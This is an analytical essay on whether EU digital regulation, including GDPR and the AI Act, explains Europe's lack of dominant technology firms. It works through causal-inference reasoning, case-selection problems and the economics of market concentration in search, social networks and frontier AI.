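# Inferring a regulation's effect from the absence of dominant firms

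## The claim that regulation explains Europe's missing technology giants

The European Union regulates digital business more strictly than the United States does. Its laws cover personal data, online platforms and, since 2024, artificial intelligence. Europe also has few large technology companies. Only four of the world's top 50 in 2024 were European, according to *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

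Many politicians, scholars and commentators note that Europe regulates heavily and has no dominant technology firm (a company that leads a market worldwide and is hard to displace), and they infer that the regulation is the cause. Both premises can be observed and are roughly right. The conclusion is a claim about what would have happened if the rules had not existed and all else had been the same. Nobody can observe a Europe without those rules, so the argument depends on what one uses as a substitute for it.

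### Who makes the claim

Chander (2014) argues in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* that law "enabled the rise of Silicon Valley while simultaneously disabling the rise of competitors". Universities and venture capital (investment in young companies in exchange for part ownership) may explain why Silicon Valley outdid other parts of the United States, but Chander argues that they do not explain why so few internet hubs arose abroad. American reforms in the 1990s reduced websites' liability for what their users posted, and the country had no general privacy law. In Europe, copyright worries and "strict privacy protections hobbled Internet startups".

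On this account, legal risk holds back start-ups by deterring investors. Chander imagines a venture capital firm in 2005 considering a photo and video sharing start-up with millions of users and no profit. If a court might hold the start-up responsible for its users' copyright infringements, damages and legal fees could consume the whole investment. The firm therefore doesn't invest, and the start-up runs out of money.

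For privacy, the main example is Facebook's News Feed, which from 2006 broadcast each user's activity to friends without asking first. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required "unambiguous" consent before automated processing of personal data. Chander asks whether a European social network could have launched the feature but doesn't answer, so the example shows a plausible obstacle without identifying a European firm that tried and failed. Chander also denies having found "the DNA for economic development" and discloses that Google's research awards supported the work.

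Zarsky (2015) is more guarded in *The Privacy–Innovation Conundrum*. He sees an "inescapable linkage" between the strength of privacy law and the level of innovation in internet services, but his comparison covers only the EU and the United States, and he calls the value of such findings "extremely limited and speculative". A third factor (a confounder) in the two legal, social or economic systems might have produced both the strict law and the weak industry. The weak industry might also have led to the strict law, although Zarsky offers no theory of how.

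Still, Zarsky does not drop the idea. A study for the EU's Joint Research Centre had blamed scarce venture capital, fear of failure and American firms' head start. StudiVZ, a German social network, does not fit these explanations well. It had willing founders, funding and an early start in its home market, yet it began shutting down in 2012 as its users left for Facebook. This weakens the idea that Europeans never take the risk, but it gives little support to the privacy explanation, since Zarsky attributes Facebook's success to an apparently better product.

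By 2025 most of these hedges had gone. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* reports that US Vice President JD Vance warned the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because its digital rules had held back progress. In *Europe's Tech Strategy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Jamison (2025) called the EU's pursuit of digital sovereignty "an innovation-killing strategy". Jamison attributes the American lead to capital markets and entrepreneurial culture as well as "regulatory flexibility", but does not say how much each contributed.

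In 2026 the claim was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The headline of Bolt (2026), *Europe Has No Frontier AI Industry*, continues "but Plenty of New AI Rules". Mark (2026) makes the causal claim in its title, *Europe regulated itself out of the frontier AI race*. Twelve years earlier, Chander wrote about search engines and social networks under laws from the 1990s and 2000s, and evidence about those may not apply to language models under a law from 2024.

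Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, instead attributes the gap to more basic features of the American legal and technological system, which the EU has not managed to copy. Bruegel likewise treats EU regulation as one potential contributor to Europe's problems, but "probably not the most important".

### What is absent

"Europe has no technology giants" is false if it means that no dominant firm operates there. Europeans search with Google and socialise on Facebook, and Zarsky writes of the "hegemony" of such American firms. The absence of a European Google therefore doesn't show that European rules keep markets open to small companies.

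People who make the claim usually mean that no dominant firm started in Europe and stayed, which is closer to the truth but still has exceptions. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Jamison ranks it 25th among the world's most valuable companies, and it is the only European company on that list. SAP, from Germany, has for decades been among the leading sellers of the software that large companies use to run their accounts and purchasing. Spotify, from Sweden, has the most subscribers of any music streaming service, and it built its recommendations on personal listening data while subject to EU privacy law. A more careful claim is that Europe lacks a home-grown leader in search, social networking, general online retail, cloud computing and frontier AI.

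The word "stayed" also excludes European firms that American companies bought. Zarsky mentions Booking.com, which started in the Netherlands before the American company Priceline bought it, and Skype, which had Scandinavian founders, Estonian programmers and eventually an American owner. Zarsky leaves open whether such a sale counts as a European success or a failure. A count that leaves these firms out partly measures who buys companies, and privacy law does not obviously explain why the buyer is American.

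European rules also apply to American firms that serve Europeans, so anyone making the claim must explain why the rules would hurt only European firms. Chander answers that American companies used a "liberal home base" to become global leaders. Zarsky adds that European authorities enforced the privacy rules against American firms only partially and after the fact, while the mere existence of the rules may have discouraged founders in Europe. Both answers rely on American firms having gained an advantage from a lenient home market, so strict European rules alone would not explain the missing giants.

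### Which rules, and how large an effect

"Regulation" covers at least two bodies of law. Digital rules target data, platforms or AI, while general business rules, such as those on dismissal, bankruptcy and competition, apply to firms in every industry. A claim about regulation may be true of one and false of the other.

In The Regulatory Review's summary, Bradford rejects digital rules as the cause but includes among the alternatives Europe's creditor-friendly bankruptcy laws, which make failure costly for founders. Bankruptcy law is also regulation in the ordinary sense, so someone could agree with Bradford entirely and still say, correctly, that regulation holds Europe back. Repealing the AI Act, however, would not make bankruptcy less costly for founders. Explanations of American success also draw on both digital rules and broader law. Chander cites the legal scholar Ronald Gilson, who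 credited California's labour law, under which employees can move easily to a rival or a new firm. Chander's own list includes privacy and website liability, which are digital matters, and copyright, which also binds publishers and film studios.

People also infer from "regulation had some effect" that "without it there would be a European giant". Suppose, with invented numbers, that Europe had a 10 percent chance of producing a dominant search engine under lenient privacy law and an 8 percent chance under strict law. The strict law would cut the chance by a fifth, which is a serious loss. But Europe would lack the search engine in 90 of 100 cases even under lenient law, and the strict law would account for its absence in only two more. A study that finds a rule reduced investment supports the first claim, but the second also requires an argument about how investment leads to dominance.

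### What GDPR and the AI Act require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 directive that Chander wrote about. The EU adopted it on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018, as Lev Aretz and Strandburg note. A firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU needs a legal ground for doing so, such as consent or a contract. It must limit itself to the data necessary for its purpose, a principle known as data minimisation, and people can ask to see the data it holds about them or have it deleted. National authorities enforce the law, and a Federalist Society article puts the maximum fine at four percent of annual revenue. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, says GDPR has raised EU firms' data costs by about 20 percent relative to American peers.

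The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must, among other things, use relevant and representative data and check for discriminatory effects. Some lower-risk systems have transparency duties, and most systems have no duties at all. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and would matter most to a European company trying to become the next OpenAI.

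The Act takes effect in stages, and the EU has already changed the schedule once. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would help firms show compliance with the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay those rules by up to 16 months and start them once standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both rejected that condition and wanted fixed dates, as Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) recounts. Parliament approved the final text in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval at the end of that month.

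The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, which the Omnibus added; a transparency duty for some systems already on the market |
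| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and education (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

Raposo (2026) considers the Act overregulation and, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real". But the delay matters for judging the Act's effect. As of December 2026 the high-risk duties bind nobody, so any influence they have had so far must have come through firms' expectations.

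### Who leads in AI

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese.

Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company that also releases open-weight models. It trails both groups, but in September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest equity round any European technology company has completed. The company counts more than 125 large enterprises as customers, including Airbus and HSBC. Samsung led the round, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, names the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as a co-leader, so the EU was helping to fund the company while regulating it.

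Even so, AI start-ups raised $12.8 billion in Europe in 2024, compared with $80.8 billion in the United States, according to Bruegel. Europeans disagree about whether to keep competing at the frontier of AI. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it quit.

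### Two ways to estimate a rule's effect

Zarsky suggested treating changes of law within one jurisdiction as natural experiments. Two statistical methods do this by estimating what would have happened in Europe if the law had not changed.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one over the same period. Say that a regulated region had 100 venture deals in the year before a rule and 110 in the year after, while an unregulated region went from 80 to 100. The regulated region grew, so a simple before-and-after comparison would clear the rule of blame. But it gained 10 deals where the other gained 20, and the estimated effect is

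(110 − 100) − (100 − 80) = −10 deals.

The estimate depends on the assumption that both regions would have gained the same number without the rule. If an investment boom favoured the unregulated region that year, the estimate of the rule's effect would wrongly include the effect of the boom.

Synthetic control is useful when no single place makes a good comparison. It compares the regulated place with a weighted average of several unregulated places, with weights chosen so that the average matches the regulated place's history before the rule. Suppose the regulated country had 50 and then 58 new start-ups in the two years before the rule. Unregulated country A had 40 and 44, and unregulated country B had 80 and 100. An average with three quarters of the weight on A and one quarter on B gives 50 and 58. In the year after the rule, A has 48 start-ups and B has 120, so the weighted average is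 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 120 = 66. If the regulated country has 60, the rule's estimated effect is −6 start-ups. A close match over many earlier years makes the estimate more believable, but the method cannot separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that hit only the regulated country at the same time, such as a jump in energy prices.

Both methods need an outcome that varies. The number of dominant internet firms based in Europe was about zero both before and after GDPR, which leaves almost nothing to compare. Researchers therefore measure things that come in larger numbers, such as venture deals, new apps or the market shares of software suppliers.

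## What the absence of a dominant firm can show by itself

Most people who blame regulation for Europe's lack of a home-grown Google start from that outcome and work back to its cause. It is easier to start from a rule and work out its effects.

### Working back from an outcome

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined an effect as the difference between two outcomes for the same unit, which might be a patient, a field or a region. If Yt is the outcome for the unit u under a treatment and Yc the outcome under some alternative, the effect is

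Yt(u) − Yc(u).

Let the treatment be Europe's current rules. Yt is 1 if a dominant firm arises under those rules and 0 if none does, Yc is the same outcome without them, and the effect is Yt − Yc. If the rules prevented a dominant firm, Yt is 0, Yc is 1 and the effect is −1. If Europe would have had no dominant firm anyway, both outcomes are 0 and so is the effect. An observer sees only Yt, which is 0 in both cases, and so can't tell from it whether the rules had an effect. Holland called the impossibility of observing both Yt and Yc for the same unit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

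There are two ways to estimate what would have happened without a regulation, and both depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to assume that two units are so alike that one can stand in for the other, as people do when they treat the United States as a Europe that never passed the rules. The second is to average over many units, some affected by the regulation and some not. Studies of venture deals or apps do this, but their results are about deals or apps rather than dominant firms.

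Holland's definition also makes every effect relative to an alternative, so the claim "regulation caused it" is incomplete without one. Replacing the 1995 privacy directive with GDPR was a much smaller change than going from no privacy law to GDPR. Someone could believe that the larger change kept Europe from producing a dominant firm but the smaller one did not.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the problem with a lawsuit. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the women whose cases the court examined. The court held that they had not established the general claim for the three lower doses, though it was willing to consider it for the highest, and the claims about individual women failed.

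Europe has the rules and lacks dominant firms, but these two facts alone don't show that the rules caused the absence. That depends on whether dominant firms would have emerged without the rules. The same problem arises when a patient takes Lipitor and develops diabetes. A trial that gave the drug to some people and not to others could in principle settle whether Lipitor causes diabetes in general. It could not settle whether Lipitor caused this patient's diabetes, because that depends on whether she would have developed the disease without the drug.

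Attributing the absence of a giant to the rules requires stronger assumptions than estimating their average effect. To estimate an average effect, a researcher needs to know how often giants arise with the rules and how often they arise without them. To say that the rules prevented a European giant, the researcher must also know whether the regions without a giant under the rules are the ones that would otherwise have had one. No region can be observed both with and without the rules at the same time, so data can't reveal this directly. Dawid and Musio show that data can usually only narrow the answer to a range.

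The question is still a reasonable one. Mahoney (2012) points out that scholars ask what caused the French Revolution or the collapse of the Soviet Union, each of which happened only once. But the answers tend to change as people learn more. In Holland's example, people first say that bacteria cause a disease, then that toxins from the bacteria do, and then that certain chemical reactions do. In the same way, one person may say that European start-ups failed for lack of capital, and another that legal risk scared investors away. Both could be right, since legal risk may be one reason capital was scarce.

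### How far the absence should move a belief

Under Bayes's theorem, how much an observation should change a belief depends mainly on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose that a regulated region has a 0.9 probability of lacking a dominant firm and an unregulated one has a 0.7 probability. (The probabilities in this and later examples are invented.) Europe then had a 0.9 chance of ending up without a dominant firm if the rules matter, and a 0.7 chance if they make no difference. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29, so the absence is only weak evidence for the regulatory explanation. Someone who gave that explanation a 50 percent chance beforehand, or odds of 1 to 1, should now give it odds of 1.29 to 1, which is 56 percent.

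If an unregulated region of Europe's size and wealth had a probability of only 0.2 of lacking a giant, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and the same person should move from 50 to 82 percent. The observation is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the base rate, meaning how often a region would lack a giant whatever its rules.

Nobody has measured that base rate for a region like Europe. Ideally it would come from places that resemble Europe in every relevant way except the rules, so a figure for large, rich regions is better than one for all regions. But there are so few large, rich regions that any such figure is mostly a guess. If a market had room for only one leader and three equally able regions competed to produce it, each would miss out two times in three, which gives a base rate of about 0.7. Anyone defending a base rate of 0.2 has to argue that Europe was a strong favourite.

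Rules can do real damage even when the likelihood ratio is low. In the earlier search engine example, strict privacy law cut Europe's chance of producing a dominant firm from 10 percent to 8. The likelihood ratio is 0.92 / 0.90 = 1.02, which raises a 50 percent belief in that effect only to about 51 percent. When dominant firms are rare everywhere, their absence provides almost no information about the rules.

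The presence of a dominant firm can be more informative than its absence. Using the figures of 0.9 and 0.7, a regulated region has one with probability 0.1 and an unregulated region with probability 0.3, so finding one should lower a 50 percent belief to 25 percent. Anyone who counts Europe's missing firms as evidence should therefore also count Spotify as evidence on the other side.

On these assumptions, adding the United States to the argument leaves the ratio at 1.29. A lightly regulated America has the same chance of producing a giant whether or not strict rules would hinder Europe, so its success multiplies both probabilities by the same number. American giants help the argument only if they show what Europe's base rate would have been, which requires the two places to be alike in most other ways that matter.

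### Adding a rival explanation

The 82 percent figure came from comparing "the rules hold Europe back" with "nothing holds Europe back". But people who doubt the regulatory explanation usually think something else holds Europe back, such as scarce capital or a market divided by language.

Suppose that this rival cause would also leave Europe without a dominant firm with probability 0.9, and that someone initially considers regulation, the rival and no handicap equally likely. Weighting the three by the probability of the absence under each (0.9, 0.9 and 0.2) and dividing by the total of 2.0 gives 45 percent for regulation, 45 percent for the rival and 10 percent for no handicap. The absence therefore makes it unlikely that Europe had no handicap, but it does not help distinguish regulation from the rival, because it was equally likely under both.

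Treating the three hypotheses as exclusive is also a simplification, because real causes can act together. In the example, each handicap alone divides Europe's chance of a giant by eight, from 80 percent to 10. If both together divide it by eight twice, the chance is 1.25 percent. With "both" added as a fourth hypothesis and equal starting beliefs, the absence of a giant makes the probabilities about 33 percent for both, 30 for regulation alone, 30 for the rival alone and 7 for neither. The probability that regulation is a handicap, alone or jointly, rises from 50 percent to 63.

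This is more favorable to the regulatory explanation, but it weakens the case for repeal. If both handicaps are at work, removing the rules raises the chance of a dominant firm from about 1 percent to 10 percent, so Europe would probably still have none. The example also assumes that the handicaps arise separately, but strict rules may deter investors, and a lack of large domestic firms may make strict rules easier to pass.

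### The chance that the rules made the difference

Rules can make giants less likely without having cost Europe one. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a measure of the chance that they did, the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both did in fact occur. Under two assumptions, it equals

(P(absence given the rules) − P(absence given no rules)) / P(absence given the rules).

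With a base rate of 0.7, this is (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.9 = 0.22. With a base rate of 0.2, it is (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.78.

One assumption is that the rules never produce a dominant firm that would not otherwise have arisen. For example, if 70 of 100 regions would lack a dominant firm without the rules and 90 lack one with them, then under this assumption the 90 include all of the 70, and the rules account for the other 20. So 20 of the 90, or 22 percent, would have had a dominant firm without the rules.

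But strict rules might sometimes help a giant emerge, for example by making customers trust a local firm. Suppose that all ten giants under the rules exist only because of them. Then 60 regions would lack a giant with or without the rules, and the rules must have prevented one in the other 30 of the 90 regions that lack a giant. The probability of necessity is now 30 / 90, or 33 percent, although the average effect is still 20 regions in 100 and the data would look the same. Without the assumption that strict rules never help, Tian and Pearl's formulas give only a range, here 0.22 to 0.33 for the base rate of 0.7 and 0.78 to 0.89 for the base rate of 0.2.

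The other assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that regulated and unregulated regions would have done equally well under the same rules. If capital were scarcer in the regulated regions, so that 86 in 100 of them would have lacked a giant even without the rules, the probability of necessity would be (0.90 − 0.86) / 0.90, or about 4 percent instead of 22. Confounding matters more for Europe than the possibility of reversed effects, because almost every rival explanation of the gap is a claim about it.

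Courts have often asked whether an exposure at least doubles the risk of a harm because, under these assumptions, more than doubling the risk makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused the harm. If a region has a 0.9 probability of lacking a dominant firm under the rules, its probability of lacking one without them would have to be below 0.45 to meet that standard. Saying that the rules "probably" prevented a dominant European firm therefore requires believing that Europe would have had a more than 55 percent chance of producing one without them.

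The probability of necessity is calculated on the assumption that the rules have the stated effect. Someone who is unsure of that should multiply this probability by their updated belief, from Bayes's theorem, that the rules have the effect. The last column of the table gives the result for someone who initially thought the effect 50 percent likely and considered no rival cause.

| Chance of no giant with the rules | Chance of no giant without them | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the rules matter | Probability of necessity | Chance that the rules cost the region a giant |
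|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 51% | 0.02 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 56% | 0.22 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.50 | 82% | 0.78 | 64% |

In the middle row, a person who thinks the rules are slightly more likely than not to matter should still put the chance that they prevented the region from having a dominant firm at about one in eight.

*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the approach from all-or-nothing outcomes to outcomes with several ordered levels. This suits AI, where Europe has Mistral, a substantial company that is well short of dominant.

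### What a handful of cases can establish

Most versions of the argument compare very few places, often only Europe and the United States. The method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in 1843, compares a case where something happens with one where it does not. If the two have "every circumstance in common save one", that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Europe and the United States differ in their rules, but also in their languages, capital markets and much else, so the method does not apply.

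Mill's method of agreement is to compare cases with the same outcome, such as regions without a technology giant, and look for what they share. Holland argues that this can only rule causes out. If one of these regions is lightly regulated, strict rules cannot be necessary for the absence of a giant. If all of them have strict rules, the rules remain a possible cause, along with everything else the regions share.

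A third method, the method of residues, subtracts the part of an outcome that known causes explain and attributes the rest to the remaining cause. A commentator uses it when arguing that capital and culture explain some of Europe's gap and regulation must explain the rest. The argument works only if the list of causes is complete and someone has measured how much capital and culture explain. The encyclopedia article *Mill's Methods of Induction* notes that anyone reasoning by elimination must assume beforehand that a cause exists and is among a limited set of candidates, so someone who considers only regulation has assumed the conclusion.

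The sociologist Stanley Lieberson raised another objection in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991). With only a few cases, Mill's methods work if causes always produce their effects, but most social causes only change the odds. A single pair of regions can therefore be misleading. If the chance of lacking a giant is 0.9 in a regulated region and 0.7 in an unregulated one, then in 27 percent of pairs (0.9 × 0.3) only the unregulated region will have a giant. If the rules made no difference and both regions had a 0.7 chance of lacking one, the same pattern would still appear in 21 percent of pairs.

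How people choose their cases also matters. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined a popular claim that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had based it on studies of fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which had kept their unions weak. Geddes objected that these cases gave them "only half the information needed", since slow-growing countries might have repressed labour just as much.

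To check, Geddes scored labor repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among a group of East Asian countries, repression accounted statistically for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the wider sample of developing countries, the figure was 7 percent, and growth tended to be slightly lower where repression was higher. Among the more advanced countries in that sample, the figure was 1 percent. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, because a test with only two variables could hide a real relationship. But the pattern that had persuaded so many people came from the particular countries they had looked at.

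Someone who looks only at EU members, and finds that all of them have strict digital rules and no dominant firms, also has only half the information, because the sample includes no country with a dominant firm. Choosing countries by region can still produce a one-sided sample, as it did with the East Asian group, where growth was unusually high. A study of Silicon Valley alone has the reverse fault. It can show that American law was lenient when Google grew, but not how many other places had lenient law and produced no dominant firm.

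Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that selection bias should worry researchers even when they do not care whether their findings generalise. This applies to a commentator who wants only to explain Europe. The claim that the rules stopped a dominant firm from emerging there depends on what happens in places without such rules, so a person who has never looked at those places has no basis for it.

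### Which absences count

The obvious remedy is to add lightly regulated places that have no dominant firm, but not every such place is informative. Iceland has never produced a company as dominant as Google, and nobody would expect it to under any privacy law.

In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) address the same difficulty in research on revolutions and wars. Millions of times and places have had no revolution, and scholars can learn little from most of them. Mahoney and Goertz advise including only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. The United States in 1900 had no social revolution, but few scholars would use it to test a theory of why revolutions happen.

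Applied to technology giants, the principle rules out places too small or too poor to have had a real chance of producing one. A long list of small countries without a giant therefore neither supports nor refutes the regulatory explanation, whether their rules are strict or light. The useful comparisons are with large, rich places that have lighter rules and still no giant. Japan may be one to check. Treating the EU's 27 members as separate cases would not help much in judging its digital rules, since GDPR binds them all.

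However, possibility is a matter of degree. *Appendix F*, the case-selection appendix of a later study, notes that the principle is less useful for theories about probabilities than for those that sort cases into types. For example, people may disagree about whether a search giant was possible in a rich country of 10 million people. A low threshold for possibility includes many weak candidates and pushes the base rate of absence towards 1. A high threshold may leave only the United States and China, which both have giants, and pushes the base rate towards 0. Two people who agree on all the facts about each country can therefore still disagree about how surprising Europe's record is.

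### Why the absence still needs an explanation

The best case for the inference starts from how surprising the absence of dominant firms is. The EU has around 450 million people, high incomes, good universities and a long record of building large companies in other industries. A shortage of dominant firms in a bloc like this needs a special explanation, as it would not in a small or poor region. A supporter could reasonably say that 0.7 is far too high a base rate, and that anyone who thinks the rules are not to blame must explain the shortage some other way.

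The supporter can also point out that Europe produced no dominant firm in five markets, from search to frontier AI. Suppose the markets are independent and the base rate of producing no dominant firm is 0.7 in each. A region without a handicap would then produce none in all five only 17 percent of the time. If a handicap raises the rate to 0.9, that figure becomes 59 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 3.5, which raises a 50 percent belief that Europe has such a handicap to 78 percent.

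The five markets are not independent. Google is a leader in both search and frontier AI, and its search profits funded its AI work. If one early American lead produced the outcome in all five markets, they count as little more than one observation. They probably count as more than one but fewer than five, so Europe's record across them is better evidence of a handicap than the absence of any single firm.

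The absence of dominant firms is still evidence of some handicap. But scarce capital would also hold Europe back in all five markets. If it predicts each absence as well as regulation does, then even with independent markets and equal starting beliefs, the probabilities are 44 percent for regulation, 44 percent for capital and 12 percent for no handicap. More absences of the same kind would make "no handicap" less likely, but would not favour regulation over capital. To do that, a supporter of the regulation explanation needs to look at places or industries where only one of the two handicaps is present, such as a market with strict rules and plenty of money, and see whether leaders are missing there too.

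## What economic theory says about where dominant firms arise

Europe's lack of dominant technology firms is less surprising if a market has room for only a few such firms, or if they tend to gather in the same places. Economists have explanations for both patterns that do not depend on regulation.

### Why some markets have only a few leaders

A search engine costs a great deal to build and very little to run for one more user. For the same building cost, a firm with ten times as many users spends a tenth as much per user. Economists call this advantage economies of scale. Social networks also have network effects, meaning that the service becomes more useful to each person as more people join. If 60 of a newcomer's friends use one network and 30 use another, the newcomer will probably join the first, which increases its lead for the next person choosing.

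Economies of scale alone should matter less as a market grows, because more customers can support more firms. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that a larger market may not support more firms when firms compete by raising their own fixed spending.

Suppose that firms keep 20 percent of their sales after running costs, and that each needs a factory costing €10 million a year. A market with €500 million in annual sales leaves €100 million to pay for factories, so it has room for 10 firms. A market ten times as large has room for 100. Now suppose instead that firms win customers by outspending each other on research or advertising. A better product earns more in a larger market, so each firm has reason to spend more there. If competition leads every firm to spend 5 percent of the whole market's sales, the 20 percent can support only four firms. Both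 markets then have room for four firms, each spending €25 million in the small market or €250 million in the large one.

Symeonidis found this pattern in British manufacturing. In industries where firms had little choice about their fixed costs, larger markets were less concentrated, but this link did not hold in industries with heavy advertising or research. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that minimum concentration was higher where firms competed through such spending.

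High spending can produce a dominant firm only if it wins customers from rivals. According to *Technological concentrations*, a Times Higher Education review of Sutton's later book on technology, he classed pharmaceuticals as an industry where firms gain relatively little this way, despite their large research budgets. A likely reason is that a better heart drug takes no customers from a cancer drug.

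### The cost of training frontier AI

AI models are more like search engines than heart drugs. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out that a model is expensive to train and cheap to run, and that the same model can check computer code, plan a holiday or give health advice. A company that trains a better model can therefore win customers in many markets at once.

The spending has escalated much as Sutton's argument would suggest. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those figures include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI also cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training alone in 2025, when its revenue was $4.5 billion. Mistral's record €3 billion funding round would pay for about a month of Anthropic's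 recent computing.

Imitating an AI model may be much cheaper than developing one. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that went on the final training of models OpenAI released. Much of the rest went on finding out what works, so a follower that learns what works could copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

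So far the market has become less concentrated. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, squares each firm's percentage share and adds the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a fall from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 percent to 34. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gets about 1,150 from usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. Scores of 2,086 and 1,150 are equivalent to about five and nine equal firms. The fall is compatible with Sutton's theory, which predicts a minimum level of concentration rather than a steady rise, but it is unclear how many firms could keep up if costs keep growing at this rate.

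### Early leads and regional clusters

No company has kept a long lead in AI models. In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD counts eight developers that offer the best quality at some price, up from two developers three years earlier, and says that developers stay in this group for only a few months. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Leads may last longer among customers who have built products around one company's model, since switching is costly. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) treats this lock-in as a source of market power in AI.

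Countries' leads have been much more stable. According to Akimitsu, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models in 2025, American organisations released 68, and the rest of the world released 17.

A region can stay ahead while its companies overtake each other, partly because new leaders often come from old ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI before starting xAI. Korinek and Vipra add that skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power, and that large American technology companies have funded many of the leading labs. Europe produced one early leader, the British lab DeepMind, but Google bought it in 2014.

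Clustering makes Europe's lack of dominant firms less surprising. With eight leading firms and three equally able regions, a given region would have none only 4 percent of the time if each firm's location were independent, since (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.04. If the firms always gathered in two of the regions, a given region would have none a third of the time, and if they all gathered in one, two thirds of the time.

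However, clustering means that a small disadvantage could have a large and lasting effect if it came before an industry had concentrated in one place. If strict rules slowed European firms slightly during that period, as Chander believes happened with the internet, Europe might lose nearly all of that industry. Repealing the rules twenty years later would do little to bring it back.

### How rules could hold firms back

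The simplest mechanism is a fixed compliance cost, such as legal fees or the cost of documenting a system, that hardly varies with firm size. A €1 million annual cost is 20 percent of revenue for a firm that earns €5 million and 0.01 percent for one that earns €10 billion. It might force the small firm to drop the product but would hardly affect the large one.

Rules can also limit the data firms use or the features they offer. In *Europe's big tech contradiction* (2019), a commentary for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Andrea Renda asked how Europe could lead in data-driven innovation while its privacy law required firms to minimise data. If a recommendation system works worse with less data, a large firm has the same problem as a small one, because hiring more lawyers will not fix it.

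Some rules mainly delay launches, because firms have to complete checks first. A three-month delay may not matter much for a product that sells for ten years, but an AI model that stays at the frontier for only a few months could lose most of that time.

Uncertainty can hold firms back even when complying would turn out to be cheap. A company that can't tell whether the AI Act will treat its product as high-risk may postpone the product until the technical standards are ready.

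Finally, investors respond to the rules they expect. A fund might put €1 million into each of 100 start-ups, expecting 99 to fail and one to return €150 million. If it expects future rules to cut the winner's value by a third, it can expect only to get its €100 million back, so it has no reason to back any of them. Rules aimed at very large platforms could therefore reduce funding for small start-ups.

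### The objection that EU rules bind every seller

American firms have to follow EU rules when they sell in Europe, so it is not obvious how those rules could handicap European firms in particular. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) even argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the AI Act's costs. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with computing power above a very high threshold. Of the 12 developers that have probably passed that threshold, seven are American and one is European.

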